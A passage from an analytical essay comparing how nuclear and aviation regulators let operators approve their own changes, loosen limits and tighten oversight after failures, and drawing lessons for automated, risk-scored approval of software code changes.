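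Under the guide, a plant may also apply a change broadly and quickly when uncertainty is low, but the NRC expects a slower, phased introduction when uncertainty is higher and the change affects equipment across the plant. The NRC is mainly worried that a change to a whole class of equipment, such as testing every valve less often, could lead to many failures with the same cause.

### Twelve changes that pass alone

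The NRC expects decisions under the guide to account for the cumulative effect of changes. To see why, suppose a reactor has a core damage frequency of 40 in a million per year, and its operator proposes twelve changes that would each add 0.9 in a million. Figures in the table are per million per year.

| After change | Increase so far | Plant's total | Where the combined increase falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
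| 1 | 0.9 | 40.9 | below the lower limit of 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 41.8 | between the limits, so the total must be below 100 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 49.9 | between the limits |
| 12 | 10.8 | 50.8 | above the upper limit of 10 |

Each change, judged alone, falls in the most lenient category, but together they add more risk than the NRC would normally consider. Someone who looked only at the latest change or only at the plant's total would miss this, because the twelfth change is no worse than the first and the total is still only about half of the 100 in a million that the guide uses as a benchmark.

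Adding up the risk increases from individual changes can also underestimate their combined effect. Suppose two pumps back each other up, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. A change that doubles either pump's failure rate raises this to two in 10,000, an increase of one. Doubling both rates raises it to four in 10,000, an increase of three, whereas adding the two separate increases gives only two.

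Plants may submit several related changes together, and changes that reduce risk can offset those that increase it. The NRC limits these trade-offs. For example, a plant shouldn't accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

All this applies only to changes that the NRC reviews, because the guide explicitly excludes those that plants make without approval under 50.59. The text of 50.59 doesn't require plants to add up the increases from those changes. The baseline also shifts, because the safety report against which a plant judges each change already includes the changes it approved itself since the last update. Twelve minimal increases can therefore each pass separately, although an inspector could add them up from the plant's written records.

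### Letting plants use the calculation themselves

When the NRC rewrote 50.59 in 1999, it didn't let plants use risk calculations to decide whether a change needed approval. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal the NRC issued in July 2026, would let a plant use them to show that a change causes at most a minimal increase in the likelihood of accidents or equipment malfunctions. The plant would also have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins. Its risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must have accepted that model in an earlier application.

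The NRC's text for the new option leaves the criteria on consequences, new kinds of failure and barrier limits as they are, so a low calculated risk wouldn't exempt the shared pump controller from needing approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the option more broadly, as covering the consequences of accidents as well as their likelihood.

A separate part of the proposal would loosen the criterion on methods. Plants could change some methods of analysis without approval if they followed an NRC-approved programme for testing their models and measuring the uncertainty in them. The NRC would then check how a plant establishes that a model is credible instead of checking each model. It would still have to approve a tailored process for each method, because it doesn't think one generic process could cover such different reactors and calculations.

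This is the closest nuclear parallel to a code risk score, since the operator would run a model and use the result to approve its own change, though an outside body would have accepted the model first. In slides for a public meeting, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), the NRC asked whether the change to 50.59 would work for plants with digital systems. Software fails when particular conditions expose a mistake in its design, rather than by wearing out as a valve does, so past failure rates are a poorer guide to future failures.

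The proposal is part of a package that could save the NRC and the industry as much as $1.86 billion, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). In its August slides, the NRC estimated that the final rule would be published in December 2026. The rule was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

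On 11 June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses an industry method for deciding which changes need approval, a risk-based alternative to 50.59 for some future reactors. According to the Federal Register notice, it is for plants whose original licences relied more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment than those of today's reactors. The criteria in 50.59 require comparing a change with an older kind of safety report, so they may not fit these plants. A plant must still request an exemption from 50.59 to use the alternative.

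The guide's draft, NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025), covered only reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, which excludes all of America's existing commercial plants. The NRC's staff also warned in the draft that the new criteria wouldn't be enough without other controls, such as a programme for keeping important equipment reliable, to make sure the assumptions in the risk assessment stayed true.

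### Britain grades by what could go wrong

British operators use a simpler test. The standard nuclear site licence requires them to classify modifications by safety significance, and they commonly do so by asking how bad the result could be if the work were designed or carried out badly. They don't put a modification in a lower category when such a mistake is unlikely. A modification in the top category typically goes to the operator's nuclear safety committee, which includes outside experts, and to the Office for Nuclear Regulation before work starts. Minor modifications need only the operator's internal checks.

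This avoids relying on people to judge their own competence. It also suits cases where nobody knows the probabilities. In its draft principles for 2026, ONR similarly tells inspectors that they may concentrate mainly on the hazard where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain. The drawback is that some work that is very unlikely to go wrong gets extra scrutiny.

### What a code risk score leaves out

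Suppose one code change has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking a photo-upload page for ten minutes, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently deleting users' photos. A model that predicts only the likelihood of an incident would rate the second change a hundred times safer, but under British-style grading it would get the most scrutiny.

Meta's score partly reflects the consequences of failure, because its engineers trained it on serious failures rather than on every bug. But it treats all failures above that threshold the same, whether they cause a short outage or a lasting loss of data. Rules based on what the code does, such as Meta's exclusion of code covered by financial law and Vercel's high-risk label for payments, are closer to nuclear practice.

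A model trained on past incidents should be good at recognising changes that resemble them, but its training data will be much less help with new kinds of failure. For example, an edit might link two services that used to fail separately, which is the software equivalent of the shared pump controller. Under 50.59, that link would be a reason to seek approval even if nothing similar had ever caused an accident. A company could adopt a comparable rule, such as requiring human review of any change that makes one service depend on another for the first time.

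A percentile also doesn't track the total risk as changes accumulate. Meta's past figures for the safer half imply one outage per 2,000 changes, so 10,000 harmless-looking changes should cause about five outages. Meta's daily caps apply to individual runbooks, so they don't account for the combined risk across sources.

Software companies could keep this account more reliably than nuclear plants can. Nobody can check a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 by watching one reactor, whereas a company that merges thousands of changes a day soon learns how many of them fail. The company would first need to turn its ranks into probabilities. It could then set a monthly budget for expected outages, add up the predicted risk of every change that merged without a human reading it, and compare that prediction with what broke.

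## How does aviation decide which changes a manufacturer may approve itself?

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for every change to a certified design. Whether it can grant that approval itself depends on how much the change could affect safety and how well it has done similar work before. Past performance is not a factor in the nuclear test in 50.59. The aviation regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

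### Minor and major changes

The European rule, EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect its safety. The FAA defines minor changes in nearly the same words. EASA classes every other change as major, so the company has to establish that a change has no such effect before treating it as minor, and EASA expects it to ask if in doubt. By contrast, Vercel's model labels a pull request low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk.

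Under EASA's guidance, a change is major if it alters the aircraft's operating limits or affects a function whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the two most severe failure categories. It is also major if the company wants to show that the change is safe using a method EASA hasn't accepted for that kind of change. This condition resembles the nuclear criterion on methods of analysis.

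Major changes include cutting a new cargo door into the fuselage, rearranging a cabin enough to require a new assessment of emergency evacuation, and altering how flight-control software makes the aircraft handle. In software at the two strictest assurance levels, almost any change to the running code is major, even if it edits only one line. The main exception is adjusting a number within a range that the company has already verified.

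### What an approved company may do in Europe

A company can apply to EASA for a design organisation approval, which certifies that its staff and procedures are good enough for a stated kind of design work. According to EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, the holder may classify its own changes and approve the minor ones. A company without this approval must apply to EASA even for a minor change.

The holder must still have an authorised member of staff accept each classification, and someone must independently check any new evidence needed to show that a minor change meets the rules. The holder keeps its classification records where EASA can easily sample them. It also needs EASA's consent before revising the principles it uses to classify changes as minor or major, or before substantially reducing the number or experience of its staff. Organisations within Meta, by contrast, can choose their own thresholds.

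Since 2019, approved companies have also been able to approve some major changes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) limited this to changes "of a limited novelty" and to companies that had performed satisfactorily on similar ones with EASA involved. EASA's detailed criteria are strict:

- The design, installation and operation must be basically the same as in a project that EASA approved for the same company.
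- The company must show compliance in the same way, against the same requirements.
- EASA must have rated the company's performance medium or high on at least the latest such project, and judged it unlikely that the company had missed a breach of the rules.

EASA and the company agree on a list of the kinds of change the company may approve itself, and the company can't extend the list without EASA's agreement. Some changes can't go on the list, including changes to parts whose failure alone could cause a catastrophe and whose critical characteristics need special control. Meta's list of trusted runbooks is similar in that each runbook does one narrow job, but Meta itself decides which runbooks to trust.

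### How EASA decides what to examine

Other major changes go to EASA, which doesn't check all the evidence. The company divides its evidence into items, each covering one part of the work, and proposes how closely EASA should examine each. EASA then decides, using a method set out in its *21.B.70 Certification specifications*.

EASA first estimates how likely it is that an item breaks a certification rule without anyone noticing. This is closer to the chance that a code reviewer has missed a bug than to the probability of an accident. The estimate depends on whether the item is novel, whether it is complex, and how EASA rates the company.

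| Kind of item | Company rated high | Company rated medium | Company rated low or not yet known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither novel nor complex | very low | low | medium |
| Novel or complex, but not both | low | medium | high |
| Both novel and complex | medium | high | high |

EASA then considers whether an unnoticed breach would be critical, for instance because it could contribute to a catastrophic failure or would appreciably affect the pilots' displays and controls. It combines this with the likelihood of such a breach to assign a risk class from 1 to 4.

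| Likelihood of an unnoticed breach | If a breach wouldn't be critical | If a breach would be critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Low | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| High | Class 3 | Class 4 |

EASA examines none of the evidence for a Class 1 item and typically a small part of it for Class 2. For Class 3, it reads a large amount of the evidence and attends some of the tests. For Class 4, it reads a large amount, attends many tests and examines the results in detail. EASA can use engineering judgement to depart from these levels, and it revises them if the company has problems during the project.

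Novelty has a broad meaning here. A technology the rest of the industry has used for years is novel to a company using it for the first time. An item can also be novel because the company uses new software tools to demonstrate compliance, or because its way of passing on know-how has broken down. By this standard, an upgraded AI reviewer would probably count as novel no matter how good its predecessor's record was.

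EASA bases the company's rating on audits, the company's measured performance on earlier projects and its conduct early in the current one. EASA shares the data with the company on a dashboard. It aims to rate each technical discipline separately, so that a company's good work on cabins doesn't raise its rating for flight controls. When one item spans several disciplines, EASA normally uses the lowest rating among them.

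### Cabin lights and flight controls

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace an airliner's reading lights. On its own, this would probably be a minor change, which an approved company could approve without EASA. But suppose the lights are part of a larger refit that is major because it affects evacuation. Suppose also that the company has fitted the same lights before, the evidence is simple, and a breach wouldn't be critical.

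The manufacturer also wants to adjust the flight-control laws, the formulas that turn the pilot's commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. In a memorandum with examples for each discipline, EASA (2024) lists such laws as complex when they use feedback, and treats changes to an aircraft's handling as critical. The item is also novel if it adds a function the company has never built, such as software that reduces gust loads on the wings, but not if the company has made similar adjustments before.

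The resulting risk class depends on the company's rating:

| Item | High rating | Medium rating | Low or unknown rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar cabin lights | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Familiar kind of flight-control adjustment | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| New flight-control function | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 4 |

For lights in Class 2, EASA's electrical experts would read a summary and a few documents without attending any tests. For flight controls in Class 2, EASA would send its own crew to fly a few of the planned tests, and in Class 4 the crew would fly many of them.

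A good record reduces the scrutiny of the familiar flight-control adjustment by two classes, but not to Class 1, because the item is complex. A simple and familiar item can reach Class 1 even if a breach would be critical, so if EASA trusts the company enough, it may examine none of the evidence for a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft. British nuclear grading avoids this because it is based on the assumption that the work could be done badly. EASA's approach makes more efficient use of its experts' time, but it depends much more on rating the company correctly.

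### Delegation in the United States

The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces delegation to companies to the 1950s, when the aircraft industry was growing faster than the agency's resources and manufacturers knew their own products well. Workload is still a motive for delegating. The National Air Transportation Association's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) quotes the FAA's view that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individual delegates.

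Under the current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company sets up a unit of at least two people to perform specified functions on the FAA's behalf. The unit acts as the FAA's agent, whereas an approved European company exercises its own privilege, according to *Organization Designation Authorization* by the law firm Adams and Reese. For a new aircraft type, the unit can review the design and find that it complies, but the FAA assesses that work and issues the certificate itself. The FAA may authorise a manufacturer to approve later changes, according to the agency's *Delegated Organizations*.

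The unit's members generally work for the manufacturer, though they can be contractors, consultants or a supplier's employees. The manufacturer runs the unit under a procedures manual that the FAA has approved. The regulations in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* require the manufacturer to audit the unit periodically and keep members' other duties from interfering with their work for the FAA. A member can't issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it has reserved for itself.

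The FAA can inspect the company's facilities and records at any time and for any reason. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, it can also reconsider any delegate's decision on its own initiative, and must change or reverse a decision it finds unreasonable or unwarranted. It can suspend or end a delegation for any reason, and it took back some of Boeing's authority after two 737 Max crashes.

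### What the 2020 law changed

Those crashes also led to changes in the law. Congress had been pressing the FAA to streamline certification, partly by making full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). In December 2020, Congress repealed two important provisions of a 2018 law that served this aim. It also removed an instruction, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code, to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's manual unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. That instruction had meant the FAA needed evidence of a problem before it could withhold a function.

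The new law also gave the FAA a say in who becomes a delegate. Previously, companies appointed unit members under FAA-approved procedures. The U.S. Code now requires the FAA to approve or reject, within 30 days, each member chosen since January 2022 by a company that designs aircraft or their equipment. The FAA may not leave that decision to the company, and it can withdraw its approval later. If the company meets certain conditions, a candidate can start work provisionally while the FAA decides. If the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made in the meantime.

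If the failure of a feature on an airliner or other large aeroplane could be catastrophic or hazardous, the law requires the FAA to review and validate any assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly pilots will react to a warning, before it delegates findings on that feature. Investigations of the 737 Max had questioned assumptions of this kind. The FAA can skip this review if it considers the task routine.

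It makes sense to use limited expert time here. An outsider who checks only paperwork based on a mistaken assumption can easily miss the error, as happened at San Onofre.

Supervisors at companies that build large aeroplanes now face civil fines for interfering with a delegate's work. However, a delegate must first report interference to an office within the company, which investigates and reports to the FAA. The company also still pays the delegate's salary, and it wants the aircraft approved. FAA approval of each delegate should keep out unqualified people but does less to protect qualified ones from pressure at work.

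### One design, many aircraft

Nuclear and aviation regulators also differ in what they license. Each American reactor has its own licence and safety report, and its operator applies 50.59 to that plant. The operators of two plants could therefore buy the same pump and reach different conclusions about whether it needs approval. An aircraft's type certificate covers the design, however many aircraft the manufacturer builds to it.

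The World Nuclear Association's *Aviation Licensing and Lifetime Management* notes that the original designer also keeps helping to respond to safety problems throughout the design's life. After a serious event, the aviation authority in the designer's country can issue an airworthiness directive based on the designer's proposed solution. Authorities in other countries then require their own operators to act, so the fix reaches the whole fleet.

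The association considers international standardisation of design approval and change management a major reason for the fall in fatal air accidents. But it represents nuclear companies, which would benefit from selling one reactor design in many countries. Better engines, navigation and training also made flying safer over the same decades. A shared design can still help, because hundreds of aircraft of the same design will reveal a rare fault sooner than one reactor, and the designer can use what it learns from one aircraft to fix the rest.

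A mistake in a shared design also affects everything built to it. San Onofre's faulty steam generators closed one plant, whereas the 737 Max crashes grounded a worldwide fleet for 20 months. Software companies are closer to aviation here, because a change that Meta merges can eventually reach all its users. One wrong approval can do widespread harm, though the company should also learn about it quickly.

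### Who judges the record

Meta and EASA both give more freedom to those with a good record and are cautious about those with little or none. But Meta's own staff decide which failures count as incidents, how many reverts are too many and how far back to look. A European manufacturer can see its rating and argue for a better one, but EASA makes the final decision. To earn the right to approve a particular kind of major change itself, the manufacturer must also cite earlier projects in which EASA took part.

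A team that judges itself can end up with an inflated record without cheating, if it gives itself the benefit of the doubt each time someone asks whether a brief outage counts as an incident.

Once a runbook earns automated approval, its record also stops gaining rejections, because people no longer read its changes. Reverts and incidents still count against it, but they won't reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. EASA has the same problem with companies whose evidence it has stopped examining, so it samples their project files to check that they still deserve its confidence. Anthropic samples automated approvals for a similar purpose, but the people who check them work for Anthropic.

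## How do regulated industries loosen a limit, and what makes them tighten it again?

Regulators usually raise a safety limit a little rather than abolish it. They ask for evidence first and keep the power to lower the limit again. How well this works depends on what evidence they ask for and what would make them reverse the change. One of the clearest successes is the rule on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport.

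### Twin-engine flights far from airports

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if both stop, it can only glide. US rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. This ruled out many direct routes across oceans. As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for a longer limit, and the FAA extended it in stages under a scheme called ETOPS (now short for extended operations). It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977 and much longer times later. The FAA (2007) describes this history in the rule that turned ETOPS from guidance into regulation.

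Each later stage has a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The rates below are the current ones, from FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

| Longest permitted diversion | First allowed | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the other engine during the longest diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | about 1 in 17,000 |
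| 240 minutes | 2007, in certain regions | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The last column is the shutdown rate multiplied by the length of the diversion, assuming that one engine's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. An aircraft with a 240-minute limit can be twice as far from an airport as one with a 120-minute limit, yet it is less likely to lose its second engine on the way, because the FAA tightened its reliability standard by a larger factor than it extended the permitted distance.

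Meta's move from the 25th to the 50th percentile roughly doubled the share of changes that could qualify. To keep the total number of incidents level, Meta would have needed to halve the incident rate per change, but admitting riskier changes would normally raise the average rate. Under ETOPS, by comparison, the total number of engine failures fell.

The FAA also asks for a long record. An aircraft model with a particular engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service with the world's airlines before the FAA judges its shutdown rate. Under the guidance in place before 2007, each airline also had to fly that aircraft for a year before a 120-minute approval, and for another year at 120 minutes before a 180-minute approval. The FAA could shorten these one-year periods. It also allowed 15% extensions of the two limits, to 138 and 207 minutes. The 207-minute approval applied only in the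 North Pacific, when weather or airport conditions made a normal 180-minute flight impossible.

A new aircraft has no record, so the FAA created a way for Boeing's 777 to win approval without one. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the design flaws that caused trouble in its earlier aircraft. It must also fly test diversions of the maximum length, some of them on one engine, and track every problem until it is fixed. The nearest equivalent for a new AI reviewer is Anthropic's practice of planting malicious changes.

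After approval, the FAA monitors the average shutdown rate over the past 12 months. If the worldwide fleet's rate exceeds its limit, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval. An airline whose own rate is too high must investigate and report its findings. If the shutdowns continue and the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem in how the airline runs its ETOPS flights, it may shorten the airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its approval.

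The FAA doesn't revoke an airline's approval for a high engine shutdown rate alone, because a small fleet can exceed the limit by bad luck. In the agency's example, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft flies 730,000 engine-hours a year and could have seven shutdowns in that time without exceeding 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft would exceed that limit after one shutdown and stay above it for a year.

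Meta's test for runbooks has the opposite bias, because a runbook must go 60 days without an incident, however many changes it makes. Suppose one change in 2,000 causes an incident, as Meta's past figures imply for the safer half. A runbook that makes 10 changes a day would then pass about 74% of the time, while an equally safe one that makes 100 a day would pass about 5% of the time. A maximum incident rate combined with a minimum number of changes, as in ETOPS, would be fairer to runbooks that make many changes and harder to pass for those that make few.

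The shutdown rate doesn't cover every danger, though. In August 2001, a twin-engine airliner ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because its crew didn't know about a leak. The pilots glided to a safe landing. Even reliable engines stop without fuel, so the 2007 rule required a low-fuel warning on new designs.

Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. The FAA attributes much of the decline in shutdowns to its own requirements. Engines would probably have improved anyway, but the scheme gave manufacturers a commercial reason to find the cause of each shutdown, because a lower rate allowed flights on more routes.

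### Boeing loses authority and gets it back

The FAA had already delegated a great deal to Boeing when two accidents made it reconsider. Boeing's delegated unit approved parts of new designs and also issued airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to operate.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Late in development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the control surface on the tail. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents describing the increase to the FAA, and that key FAA engineers didn't know about it. A code change can also grow after it has received a low risk score, so a company should score the final version before merging it.

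In October 2018, MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air jet, which crashed into the sea. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond. That December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the second crash and three months after the estimate.

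Later that year, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. The 737 MAX decision didn't address the fault very well, because a flawed design had caused the crashes, while an individual aircraft's certificate mainly concerns whether the factory built it to the approved design.

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) reports that four key bolts were missing. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself at the time, so it must have certified this aircraft. Its inspectors had little chance of noticing the missing bolts at the final check, because the cabin wall covered that area.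 Taking a decision away from the manufacturer doesn't help much if the outside inspector looks too late or in the wrong place.

This time the FAA acted quickly. According to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day and within a week had announced an audit of the production line and its suppliers. On 24 January, the FAA (2024) said it wouldn't let Boeing expand 737 MAX production, which held output to 38 aircraft a month. The agency had never imposed such a cap before.

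It has since loosened both restrictions in steps.

| Date | What the FAA allowed | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing issues certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks | a review of production quality |
| 17 October 2025 | production rises from 38 to 42 a month | inspectors' reviews, and goals that Boeing had set with the FAA |
| May 2026 | production rises from 42 to 47 a month | a further FAA review and Boeing's performance indicators |
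| 20 July 2026 | Boeing issues certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft | eight months of comparable findings by Boeing and the FAA |

Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing based its case for the October production increase on safety guidelines and performance goals agreed with the FAA. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), chief executive Kelly Ortberg calls all the key indicators "very positive" before the next increase. They include hours of rework and the amount of work finished out of sequence. These indicators can get worse long before an aircraft fails in flight, so they are more useful than accidents as a trigger for tightening the limit. The software equivalents would be rejections and reverts, if people still read enough changes to reject some.

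The alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) announced in September, let the agency compare Boeing's checks with its own. The FAA (2026) reports that the findings were comparable. If FAA inspectors had kept finding faults in their weeks while Boeing's staff found none in theirs, the agency would have had good reason to distrust Boeing's checks. However, Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and the comparison couldn't reveal faults that both sides missed.

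A software company could run a better version by randomly assigning low-risk changes to a human or an automated reviewer and comparing what each rejects. This would also avoid the weakness in Vercel's comparison, where engineers could choose human review.

The FAA also returned the certificates so that its inspectors could spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they are more likely to see a missing bolt. The agency has kept closer control over new designs. When it approved the smallest 737 MAX in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other safety-critical subjects.

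Each increase in the production cap was between 10% and 12%. Boeing next wants to build 52 aircraft a month, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). It hasn't yet shown that it can sustain 47, and *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that doing so will take until next year. A new production line in Everett, Washington, was added to Boeing's production certificate in November. But *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA must finish an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from that line or speed up production.

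The FAA imposed the cap within three weeks of the door-plug failure and took 21 months to relax it. Boeing waited more than six years to get all its certificate authority back. If code approval follows this pattern, a company that suspends automated approval after a serious incident will take much longer to restore it than it took to grant it originally. The wait should be shorter than in aviation because software companies can collect evidence faster than aircraft manufacturers and have no regulator to persuade, although the engineers who cleaned up after the incident may still need convincing.

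### More inspection as performance falls

The FAA had to improvise its cap on Boeing, but the NRC has a standing system for deciding when a nuclear plant needs more attention, the Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000. Every plant gets a baseline programme of inspections regardless of its record, and NRC inspectors are based at each site. Plants also report performance indicators, such as how often the reactor has shut down unexpectedly.

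The NRC assigns a colour to each indicator and to each inspection finding that is more than minor. When it can calculate how much a finding increases core damage frequency, it rates the finding green if the increase is below 1 in a million per year, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000 and red above that. The colours determine what happens next, roughly as follows.

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
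| --- | --- |
| All green | baseline inspection only |
| One or two white | inspectors check that the plant has found and fixed the causes |
| One yellow, or three white in the same area of safety | a broader inspection, including whether the problem extends to other equipment |
| One red, several yellow, or serious problems that persist | a much larger inspection of how the whole plant is run |
| Unacceptable performance | the NRC doesn't let the plant operate |

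A plant's managers therefore know in advance what a bad result will lead to, and inspectors don't have to win an argument each time they want to inspect more closely. A white finding normally counts for at least a year, even if the plant fixes the fault in a week. Meta's rule for runbooks is cruder, because a runbook either qualifies for automated approval or doesn't. Adams and colleagues mention no middle stage in which people check more of its changes.

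But a plant with bad results gets more inspectors without losing any of its authority to approve changes under 50.59. The NRC can also loosen the triggers. It originally moved a plant to the third row of the table after two white results in one area, and later raised the number to three.

A plant with a serious problem can keep its green rating if inspectors miss the problem and the indicators don't measure it.

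### Davis-Besse

This happened at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio that the NRC regarded as a good performer until March 2002. The water in its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal nozzles for the control rods pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and if one cracks, acid can leak out and corrode the lid.

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of these nozzles, which could eventually make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002, because an extra shutdown would be expensive. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February if FirstEnergy ran the reactor slightly cooler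 and took other precautions.

The NRC relied partly on an estimate of the risk from a nozzle breaking off, which left out the possibility that leaking acid was corroding the lid itself. When workers repaired a cracked nozzle that March, they found a cavity about the size of an American football, where acid had dissolved more than six inches of steel. Only the lid's stainless-steel lining was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining was less than half an inch thick and was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold that pressure.

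The extra six weeks probably made little difference to the cavity, which had been growing for at least four years. FirstEnergy had missed or explained away many signs of it in that time, and the risk estimate included none of them. Acid deposits had built up on the lid, and rust was clogging air filters inside the containment building so fast that staff had to change them every couple of days.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the NRC's estimate was above the risk it generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general had already concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed the inspector general's conclusion.

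When the NRC itself judges a change under Regulatory Guide 1.174, it treats the numerical limits as approximate. Davis-Besse is a good argument against that flexibility, because a fixed limit would have closed the plant by the end of December, even with a flawed estimate. A software company that sets a trigger for lowering its threshold will also be tempted to treat the trigger as approximate, because it will probably go off when the review queue is long and the managers have a deadline.

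The NRC then tightened its oversight sharply. It gave Davis-Besse a red finding, kept the plant shut until March 2004, and ordered regular inspections of the reactor lids at all plants of the same general type.

### The loosening of nuclear oversight in 2026

The NRC is now reducing its oversight again. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that on 30 March the agency adopted changes to the Reactor Oversight Process that should cut the hours spent on direct baseline inspections by 38%. The NRC dropped procedures it considered redundant and changed how inspectors decide whether a finding is "more than minor", so that they report fewer problems of very low significance. The changes carry out parts of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear development, and of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025.

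The reactor licensing proposal of July 2026 would add to this by loosening 50.59. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, lists the final rule for 26 February 2027, about two months later than the NRC estimated in its August slides. It also lists a further proposal on licensing and operational oversight for 14 September, with a final rule in March 2027.

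Another rule on the timeline, planned for 30 September, would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who review reactor safety questions and advise the NRC in public. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to reduce the committee to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are truly new or noteworthy.

The main argument for these changes is the industry's safety record. Unexpected reactor shutdowns are much rarer than in the 1980s, and no American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the new inspection programme will "right-size" oversight and let the agency and the industry concentrate on what matters most. The NRC (2026) says the programme matches the intensity of oversight to actual safety performance.

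This makes sense. A trivial finding takes up the time of the inspector who writes it up and the engineer who answers it. EASA also looks at less of a company's evidence when the company has done well. The 38% cut applies to baseline inspections, so the NRC can still send extra inspectors to a plant with bad results.

However, plants achieved their good record while the NRC was inspecting them more, so the record doesn't show how they will perform with less inspection. The cut is also large compared with the steps in the aviation cases, and the NRC is making it while planning to loosen self-approval and shrink its advisory committee. If plants perform worse in a few years, it will be hard to know which of these changes caused it.

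I worry most about the NRC's ability to notice problems. Suppose inspectors find problems in proportion to the hours they spend looking. With 38% fewer hours, 100 findings would become 62 at plants that hadn't changed at all. Plants could have 60% more problems, and inspectors would still report about the same number as before. The real loss should be smaller if the NRC has cut only redundant work. The plants' own indicators also don't depend on inspectors' hours. But the stricter test for "more than minor" further reduces the number of findings, and the NRC relies partly on findings from baseline inspections to decide when to send more inspectors.

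The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had green results while acid was eating through its reactor lid. Some early signs, such as filters clogged with rust, would have looked minor on their own. An inspector with less time and a higher threshold for reporting problems is less likely to ask why the filters keep clogging.

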